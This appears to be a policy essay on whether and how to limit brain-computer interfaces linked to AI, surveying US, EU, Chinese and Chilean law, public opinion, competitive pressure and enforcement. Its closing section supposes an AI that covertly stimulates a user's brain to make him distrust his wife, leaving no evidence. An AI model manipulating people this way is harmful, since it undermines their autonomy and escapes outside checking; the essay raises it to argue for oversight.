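Vermont's H.814, *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026), came closest of any American bill to regulating coupling. As introduced, it would have barred manufacturers from letting a BCI bypass a person's conscious decision-making without specific written consent. The person would have had to consent separately to each category of action the device performed. They could have withdrawn consent as easily as they gave it, and consent obtained by manipulating their brain would not have counted. Each violation could have cost up to $10,000.

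An epilepsy patient could have met this requirement by agreeing to pulses that stop seizures. The company with the AI implant would have had more trouble, because it can't list everything a general-purpose AI might do. It would have been tempted to write one category that covered it all, such as "helping me think". The bill's definition of a "consciousness bypass" also mentioned only electrical and optical stimuli, so makers of ultrasound devices might have argued that they were exempt.

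Vermont's governor signed a much weaker law on May 18, 2026. In it, the General Assembly recognises six rights, including neural data privacy and protection from unauthorised changes to mental functions critical to personality. The law contains no definitions, consent procedure or penalties for violations. A state advisory council has until January 15, 2027 to recommend definitions and further protections, so the consent rule could return.

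### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation mainly covers products with a medical purpose, but an annex adds six groups of products that have no medical purpose. One group is brain stimulators that change the activity of neurons by sending electrical currents or magnetic or electromagnetic fields through the skull. In 2022 the European Commission put these stimulators in class III, the highest risk class, even when they are worn on the head.

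A company couldn't justify the risks of a brain implant for healthy people by pointing to a medical benefit, because the implant has none. The regulation requires the implant to present no risk, or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of protection for people's health. This standard is hard to meet when the product requires brain surgery on a healthy person.

The wording of the annex leaves some gaps. A non-medical ultrasound stimulator seems to fall outside the group because ultrasound is a mechanical wave rather than a current or an electromagnetic field. An electrode already under the skull might also fall outside it, since its current doesn't have to penetrate the skull.

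The reading implant doesn't stimulate anything, and the annex's group for surgical implants covers only those meant to modify the anatomy or hold body parts in place. Read literally, the regulation therefore puts a headset that sends a weak current into the brain in its highest risk class but doesn't cover a non-medical implant that only reads. General product safety law would still require the implant to be safe, but it doesn't require approval before sale.

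The company may not be able to use this gap. The Commission can add product groups to the annex, and surgeons who operated without a medical reason would still have to answer to national medical law. A company that sold the same implant to patients would have to meet the medical requirements anyway. France's 2021 bioethics law also lets the government ban techniques and equipment that alter brain activity if it suspects a serious danger to health.

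Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. According to an explanatory recital, "machine-brain interfaces" could make such manipulation easier because they give more control over the stimuli a person receives. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

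The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban give the example of a game, played with a brain-reading headset, that secretly gets the player to reveal information such as bank details, much as Martinovic and colleagues' experiment did. The guidelines also make clear that the ban doesn't apply to brain interfaces in general. An implant that openly answered its user's questions would be legal under this rule, however closely it connected the user to the AI. A regulator would have to prove both manipulation and significant harm, which would be difficult if the user had come to like what the AI was doing.

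Some of the Act's other duties already apply. Developers have had to document their general-purpose models since August 2025, and companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious, since August 2026. The stricter duties for high-risk systems, which include risk management and human oversight, don't apply yet but will cover AI in many medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2027 as the start date for such products, and the Commission's November 2025 simplification package provides for a delay of up to a year.

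The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using any personal data, and usually explicit consent for using health data or biometric data that identifies someone. It doesn't mention neural data. A recording that reveals epilepsy is clearly health data, but a decoded request to open a spreadsheet may not be. The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) calls for further safeguards for neural data and clear guidelines for devices sold directly to consumers. It also calls for lifelong care for people with neural implants, which would have helped the Argus II users.

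On September 8, 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published the statement "Governing Neuro-AI". The statement focuses less on individual devices and more on the infrastructure that collects, processes and reuses brain data. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), the group wants data protection law to define neural data and cover inferences drawn from it. The group also recommends protecting people when others use such inferences to make important decisions about them, building public capacity to govern the infrastructure, and checking whether existing EU law is adequate.

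The change of emphasis makes sense because decoders trained on many people need less data from each new user. A decoder can work on someone who refused to share their own recordings because thousands of others agreed to share theirs. But the group's advice isn't binding, and the group also wants Europe to be able to develop "Brain Foundation Models", large AI models trained on brain data. Its recommendations would give the public more control over the data without limiting how closely anyone could connect to an AI.

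### China

China has treated BCIs as an industry to build. According to NSCEB, a strategy the government issued in July 2025 names them as a "future industry" alongside quantum technology and 6G, and aims for a safe and reliable BCI industry by 2030. In March 2026 Chinese regulators cleared an implantable BCI for sale, which NSCEB says no other country had done. An official standard on terminology for medical BCIs took effect in January 2026, which should help companies and reviewers describe devices consistently.

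The March approval doesn't permit sales to healthy buyers. China's definition of a medical device includes products that examine or regulate the body's processes, so the company would probably need approval from the medical products regulator for a non-medical implant too.

In February 2024, China's science ministry released ethics guidance that is more open to enhancement than the Organization of American States' principle of exclusively therapeutic use. It prioritises restoring lost functions but allows some research into non-medical uses, such as regulating attention, sleep or memory, if the research is strictly regulated and has a clear benefit. The guidance covers research and doesn't authorise sales.

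A more unusual rule on research ethics, which is binding and has been in force since December 2023, requires a second review by outside experts for certain sensitive projects. These include clinical research that uses invasive BCIs to treat neurological or psychiatric conditions, and the development of "human–machine fusion" systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. The company's stimulating implant would almost certainly need this review, and a headband might too if its effects were strong enough. However, the experts can approve the project, and the rule sets no specific limit on how much influence is acceptable.

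NSCEB is right that China has no privacy or security rules specific to neural data that would slow its companies down, but China's general privacy law requires separate consent for sensitive data, including biometric and health data. The Chinese government has wide access to data that companies hold, so consumer privacy rules give users little protection from the state. The United States has no federal rules specific to neural data either.

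### UNESCO, Chile and the dispute over neurorights

UNESCO's recommendation asks governments to address problems including pressure on people to enhance themselves and children's use of neurotechnology. It also calls for national rules against misuse at work and warns about products that influence behaviour or foster dependency, according to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*. The recommendation addresses companies and research organisations as well as governments, according to Inside Privacy.

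UNESCO's national commissions in Britain, Canada and Germany point out that one country's decisions about neurotechnology at work or in schools can affect others, and that brain data can travel around the world in milliseconds. But UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology is not binding, so a company could ignore it wherever no government has made it law. The United States, home to Neuralink and Merge Labs, is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

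Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require that scientific and technological development respect physical and mental integrity, and that the law protect, in particular, brain activity and the information it produces. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, later bought an Insight headset from the American company Emotiv. He complained that Emotiv stored his brain data on its servers and that he couldn't export his own recordings without paying for a licence.

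In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete a customer's data. Emotiv had argued that it could use anonymised data for research, but the court held that this needed specific consent. It also told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset and how it handled data. The ruling shows that a court can enforce a general right to mental integrity against a foreign company. But the headset only reads brain activity, and the court objected to how Emotiv had sold it and used the data, so a seller with proper consent and official approval might have won.

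Supporters of "neurorights" want more countries to adopt rights written for the mind, such as mental privacy. They argue that older human rights law was written on the assumption that nobody could reach a person's thoughts directly. Opponents reply that existing law protects privacy and freedom of thought, and that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects mental integrity. In their view, adding new rights could weaken existing rights by implying that those rights don't cover the brain.

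The article *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* suggests that opponents of new neurorights are winning. It cites reports from United Nations, European and OECD bodies that found no evident need for new rights, and says the Neurorights Foundation has removed its call for them from its website. Vermont's 2026 law shows that new neurorights still appeal to some legislators.

New rights might not stop the company. Its customers could cite cognitive liberty, the claimed right to decide for oneself whether to alter one's mind by technical means, to argue that they should be allowed to buy the implant. Vermont's original bill listed cognitive liberty as a right, but the enacted law replaced it with protection against discrimination. A right to mental integrity would mostly protect people who hadn't consented. Neither right settles what the law should do about a healthy adult who asks for the device.

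### Data, devices and coupling

The GDPR and most of the American state laws regulate data, so a company could comply by changing its consent forms, its contracts and the way it stores recordings, and still sell the same implant.

The rules on devices are a much bigger obstacle, but they depend largely on physical risk. The FDA has reason to refuse a brain operation that offers a healthy person little medical benefit. If the company could build an equally capable link that was as safe as headphones, most of that reason would disappear, even though the AI would have just as much access to the user's mind.

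Very few rules concern how closely a person is coupled to an AI. The EU's ban on manipulation applies only when the AI causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Vermont's dropped clause would have regulated devices that act without the user's conscious decision, but would have allowed them with the user's written consent. China's ethics rule for human–machine fusion is the only binding rule described here that applies according to how strongly a system affects the person. It requires a second opinion, but even this rule sets no limit on how closely a consenting adult may be joined to an AI.

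## What a limit would cost and whether it would hold

A limit on enhancement could keep patients from getting brain implants even if the law exempted every medical device. Developing an implant is expensive however many people use it, so a company with few customers struggles to earn the money back. Suppose development costs $1 billion, and 20,000 patients would each bring in $30,000 after the cost of making the device. The company would lose $400 million. Another 200,000 healthy customers, bringing in $5,000 each, would turn that loss into a profit of $600 million. If investors expected a law to rule out the healthy customers, they might not fund the patients' device.

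The figures are invented, but small markets have already hurt patients. NeuroVista ran out of money while Rita Leggett depended on its implant, and Second Sight stopped making a retinal implant that only a few hundred people had. Merge Labs, by contrast, raised $252 million without naming a medical use.

A medical market could still be large enough to pay for development. About 165 million Europeans live with a brain condition, according to the European Brain Council's *Event highlights a European strategy for neurotechnology*, though today's implants would help only a small fraction of them. Governments could also fund development, as they sometimes do for rare diseases. Healthy customers wouldn't necessarily help patients, because the two groups would compete for the same few surgeons.

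Uncertainty about what counts as treatment could do as much damage as a smaller market. A company might spend years testing a memory implant on people in their seventies, only for a regulator to decide that ordinary forgetfulness isn't a disease. RAND's *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) separates augmentation from treatment, rehabilitation and optimisation, so a rule that only divides therapy from enhancement may leave many devices in dispute. A regulator could reduce the risk by giving companies a binding decision on whether a device counts as treatment before a trial starts.

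Restricting developers' access to brain data may also slow the development of BCIs, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Decoders improve with recordings from many people, so a privacy rule aimed at headbands could leave a paralysed person with a worse speech implant.

### What disabled people ask for

Disability organisations have mostly asked for a say in the rules rather than for fewer of them. In *Brain-computer Interface Technology*, the European Network on Independent Living (ENIL) welcomed UNESCO's emphasis on involving users but said the draft recommendation paid too little attention to how neurotechnology would affect disabled people. ENIL's *Disabled People at the forefront of new technology* adds that taking part must be voluntary, well informed and meaningful. Neither text opposes a limit on enhancement.

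Consulting users would help lawmakers avoid banning functions that sound frivolous to healthy people. In a 2021 survey of American adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), 77 per cent favoured implants that help paralysed people move. When Pew asked about implants for searching the internet by thought, without mentioning disability, 25 per cent were in favour and 42 per cent were against. Yet such an implant could let someone who can't move their hands look something up without asking a carer.

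Disabled people may want enhancement as well. *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* (Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues, 2026) describes a preliminary experiment in which participants more readily accepted a BCI that improved concentration when its user was disabled, although the device did the same thing for everyone. A law that followed this intuition would give disabled people access to enhancements that it denied to others, while one that ignored it might forbid a paralysed man to enhance his memory.

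### The right to alter one's own mind

Even a limit that did not harm patients would restrict healthy adults. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, argues in her book *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) for cognitive liberty, by which she means self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. It includes a right to use neurotechnology and a right to refuse it. Adults already alter their minds with coffee, meditation, antidepressants and years of study, and most of these require no proof of medical need. On this view, the state should make sure buyers know the risks, then let them decide.

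Farahany supports constraints on the companies. The Duke Institute for Brain Sciences' *Battle for your brain* presents her as warning that the technology could expose brain data to corporations and governments, and she helped write the proposal for guardian models and duties of loyalty. Others use the same term, "cognitive liberty", mainly to argue for caution. Geneva Academy's *Delivering Responsible Neurotechnologies Governance* (2026), for example, describes neurotechnology as a profound risk to cognitive liberty.

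The objection is strong against a ban based only on disapproval, but weaker against a ban on devices that could impair the user's ability to change their mind later, because someone who values self-determination has a reason to protect that ability. The objection also assumes that one person's choice leaves everyone else free to choose differently.

### When refusing becomes expensive

That assumption fails if an implant helps people beat their rivals. Suppose two lawyers, Ana and Ben, are competing for a promotion. The money, surgery and risk involved in getting an implant subtract 3 points from its user's result. The implant also improves the user's work, which adds 1 point whatever the other lawyer does. If only one lawyer has an implant, that lawyer is more likely to be promoted, which moves 5 points to them from the other. The table gives Ana's result first and Ben's second.

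| | Ben refuses | Ben adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana refuses** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **Ana adopts** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

If Ben refuses, Ana gains 3 by adopting. If Ben adopts, she loses 2 by adopting but 5 by refusing. She does better with the implant either way, and so does Ben. They both adopt and each lose 2, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither adopted. A law against compulsory implants wouldn't help, because nobody forced them.

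More generally, let *c* be the cost of the device, *g* the benefit that doesn't come at a rival's expense, and *a* the advantage taken from a rival. Both people adopt, and both regret it, when

*g* < *c* < *g* + *a*

If *g* rose from 1 to 4, both lawyers would adopt and each would be 1 point better off than before, so a ban would make them worse off. The trap is therefore most likely where people compete for a fixed prize, such as places at a university, and least likely where better work benefits everyone, as in medical research.

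Pew found that 60 per cent of Americans thought most people would feel pressure to get a brain implant if implants became widespread, and 62 per cent thought implants would make people more productive at work.

The argument applies to BCIs only if a device gives healthy people a real advantage, the advantage outweighs the drawbacks, and rivals can't get the same benefit from something cheaper. No current device meets the first condition. According to RAND, no BCI on sale has been shown to reliably raise people's abilities above normal human levels in real-world conditions. For now, a worker who feels forced to keep up is far more likely to need a subscription to an AI assistant than a BCI.

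Even without competition, employers can make neurotechnology hard to refuse. In March 2026, Britain's data protection regulator had 20 members of the public discuss neurotechnology over three online sessions. Many of them opposed using brain data to track employees' focus or students' productivity, according to Nesta's *A citizens’ jury exploring public views on neurotechnology and neurodata*. They doubted that workers could easily withdraw consent if their boss had asked for it. Many were comfortable with devices that detect fatigue in drivers and heavy machinery operators. That distinction is sensible, but a company could introduce a headband for safety and later use it to measure effort.

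### Armies and rival countries

Armies have stronger reasons than lawyers to adopt early, since the loser of a war may lose everything. In 2018 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme to develop non-surgical, two-way interfaces for able-bodied soldiers, with intended uses that included controlling groups of drones. In 2021 the US government restricted exports to Chinese military research institutes, citing work that included "purported brain-control weaponry". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, addressed the subject in *Innovations Dialogue 2025 Neurotechnologies and their Implications for International Peace and Security* (2026), but no arms-control treaty specifically limits BCIs.

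People who oppose acting alone say a country with a limit would fall behind China in medicine and industry as well as in war. Most of the British jurors cautioned against a blanket ban, partly because it might put the UK at an economic disadvantage.

A ban on selling enhancement implants would give up less than this suggests. The implant that China cleared for sale in March 2026 is a medical device, and a country could develop competing medical implants while forbidding sales to healthy people. Its army could also continue research under separate rules, although exempting soldiers from the ban would leave them unprotected when they have unusual difficulty refusing an implant. If implants gave a rival's soldiers a decisive advantage, the country could lift its ban, but training surgeons and building factories would take years.

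Connecting soldiers to an AI would also probably not give an army a decisive advantage. An army that wanted the fastest drones would have the same reason as a company to leave the human out. The military argument is stronger for modest aids, such as a headset that detects when a pilot is exhausted, but few proposals would ban those.

### Would only the rich merge?

Competitive pressure would push nearly everyone to adopt brain-computer interfaces. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, has the opposite worry. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) argues that the people who run the technology industry would never let the masses merge with AI, because they already separate themselves from everyone else with gated communities and bunkers. The article is mostly about uploading minds to computers, which Altman in 2016 called the "full-on-crazy version" of the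 merge.

Technology companies profit by selling widely, and Musk wants to sell Neuralink's devices to as many people as possible. This makes the prediction that the rich would deliberately keep implants from everyone else seem unlikely. But a high price could exclude people without anyone intending it. If early users earned more and spent the extra income on better devices, a head start of a few years could become a lasting gap. In Pew's survey, 57 per cent of Americans expected widespread implants to widen the gap between rich and poor, and 10 per cent expected them to narrow it.

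A ban could make this inequality worse, because wealthy people could travel to a country that allowed the operation and others could not afford to. A government that cared mainly about fairness might do better to permit and subsidise a safe device than to limit it.

### How much public support there is

A limit on enhancement implants would start with considerable public support. In Pew's 2021 survey, 56 per cent of Americans thought widespread use of implants to process information faster would be bad for society, and 13 per cent thought it would be good. Seventy-eight per cent wouldn't want one themselves. Sixty-three per cent said the idea meddled with nature and crossed a line, including 81 per cent of highly religious people and half of the least religious.

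The newer figures for implants are similar. YouGov's *Computer chip technology* (2024) found that 20 per cent of people across 17 countries and territories would consider a brain chip, while 76 per cent of Americans and 79 per cent of Britons would not. Pew Research Center's *Public opinion on the future use of brain implants* (2016) found that 32 per cent of Americans wanted an implant to improve concentration. The figure was 20 per cent in 2021, but Pew had changed the wording, so interest may not have fallen.

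People are much more open to devices they can take off. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 500 American consumers and found that 39 per cent were interested in non-invasive brain sensing for sleep, focus or mood, and 29 per cent would use devices controlled by thought (EconoTimes, *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices for Sleep, Focus*, November 2026). The survey was small and the firm invests in new technology, but the contrast with implants fits Pew's finding that 53 per cent of Americans would find enhancement more acceptable without surgery.

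In another study published in November, Wehrle and colleagues at Volkswagen and Chemnitz University of Technology asked 1,142 Germans about wearable BCIs. Each participant read one of 12 descriptions, which varied the ability involved and whether the device restored, maintained, improved or extended it. Willingness to use the device averaged 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint. Participants gave less moral approval to devices for concentration than to those for sight or hand control, and more to devices that restored an ability than to the others. Both effects were modest. The average willingness combines medical and non-medical uses, so it doesn't show that most Germans would accept enhancement.

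These answers are about products that hardly anyone has tried, and people could change their minds once a colleague had one. Support for some limit also doesn't show which limit people want. The British jury preferred strict requirements for approval, and several jurors wanted stricter ones for devices that both read and write than for those that only read. Half of the Americans in Pew's survey feared that the government would not go far enough in regulating implants, and 47 per cent feared that it would go too far.

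### What an inspector could find

A ban on implants would be fairly easy to enforce because brain surgery is hard to hide. It needs an operating theatre, a device from one of a few manufacturers, and a surgeon who could lose their licence for breaking the ban. Headbands would be much harder to trace. Many neurotechnology devices are cheap and open-source, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Navigating the neurotechnology frontier*, so a hobbyist could build a headband from published designs and connect it to an AI model at home.

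In Ana and Ben's game, each gains 3 points by adopting, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed 3 to deter them. If inspectors found 90 per cent of illegal implants, a penalty of 3.4 would be enough. If they found 5 per cent of illegal headbands, the penalty would have to exceed 60, and few courts would impose such a ruinous penalty for a headband. Local rules could still work, because a teacher can see whether a student is wearing a headband in an exam, just as they can see a phone.

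Some people would get around a ban even on implants. A doctor could, for instance, diagnose a healthy executive's ordinary forgetfulness as a memory disorder. A registry of implants would help, because it would show which surgeons had an unusual number of such patients.

Surgery abroad is harder to deal with, because no decent government would remove a working implant from someone's brain by force. A government could forbid companies at home to maintain the device, which would discourage many people from going, since decoders need retraining and batteries fail. But that ban would also leave those who went anyway without maintenance. A fairer rule would allow any repair needed for safety and forbid updates that added functions. Countries could also agree on common standards. The British jurors wanted regulators to cooperate internationally because they expected developers to exploit differences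 between countries, according to Lewis Silkin's *Neurodata on the regulatory radar* (2026).

The least visible way around a limit is a software update, which could connect a patient's cursor-control implant to an AI assistant without another operation. Licensing each function separately would help only if the implant couldn't run software without the manufacturer's digital signature.

Some users would try to get around that requirement. People with diabetes have used a security flaw in old insulin pumps to run their own software, which adjusted their insulin automatically years before companies sold anything similar. Many benefited. A rule that locked every implant would prevent that kind of invention along with the uses lawmakers feared.

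### Cloning, edited babies and doping

Three earlier limits give some idea of what makes a ban hold. After scientists announced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997, many countries banned cloning human babies. The UN's 2005 declaration against human cloning isn't binding, and the United States never passed a federal ban, but nobody has produced convincing evidence of a cloned child. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, so attempting the same with humans would have been very dangerous, and it would have offered parents little they couldn't get in other ways.

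The limit on heritable genome editing, which changes genes that children pass on, has held less well. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Few scientists wanted to follow him, partly because parents can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by choosing among unedited embryos. Commercial interest has since grown. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Altman was among the backers of Preventive, a startup researching embryo editing.

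Doping in sport has been much harder to stop, despite a world agency, a shared list of banned substances and regular tests. It is cheap and easy to hide, and it can decide who wins. Rolf Ulrich and colleagues estimated from an anonymous survey that about 44 per cent of athletes at the 2011 world athletics championships had doped in the previous year, while tests typically catch 1 or 2 per cent of athletes. At the 2014 Winter Olympics, Russian officials swapped urine samples to protect their athletes.

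BCI implants would be as visible as cloning or embryo editing, but a good one could be as tempting as doping. A ban would hold easily now, because healthy people have almost nothing to gain by breaking it. If implants started to give them a large advantage, the ban would matter much more and be much harder to enforce, especially if governments broke it, as Russia's did with doping. This favours setting a limit before there are many customers and companies to campaign against it. Setting it that early means acting on little evidence, so the law should include a review date.

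### Why stop at the skull?

A more basic objection is that any line drawn at the skull is arbitrary. People already rely on AI through screens to write, plan and make decisions, and Altman would say they have begun to merge with it. An app can also manipulate its user without a brain interface. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026) argues that other technologies also alter mental states and produce biased conclusions about people, so rules written only for neural data would leave gaps for industry to exploit. The foundation prefers rules that apply whenever a company intends to infer someone's mental state, whatever data it uses.

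Much of this objection is right. Whether a device sits inside or outside the skull makes no moral difference, and a headset that stimulated the brain could be worse than an implant that only moved a cursor. But the objection supports stricter rules for screens at least as well as it supports laxer rules for implants. Someone who thinks people already depend too much on chatbots has no reason to welcome a closer connection to AI.

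The best place for the line is where other people can no longer check what the AI is doing to someone. If a chatbot tells a man to distrust his wife, he can reread the message, show it to a friend or take it to a court. A researcher can ask the chatbot the same questions to see whether it treats other people that way. If an AI stimulates his brain and he becomes suspicious of her, he has no message to show anyone. A log would record the currents, but nobody could identify the suspicion from them, and he might sincerely say that he had come to distrust her on his own.

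Screens can also influence people in ways they don't notice, so brain stimulation differs from them in degree. But when a recommendation system makes its users angry, it does so with videos that a journalist can watch. Brain stimulation would leave no such evidence, which is a good reason to treat it more strictly than screens, even if the law on screens also becomes much stricter.
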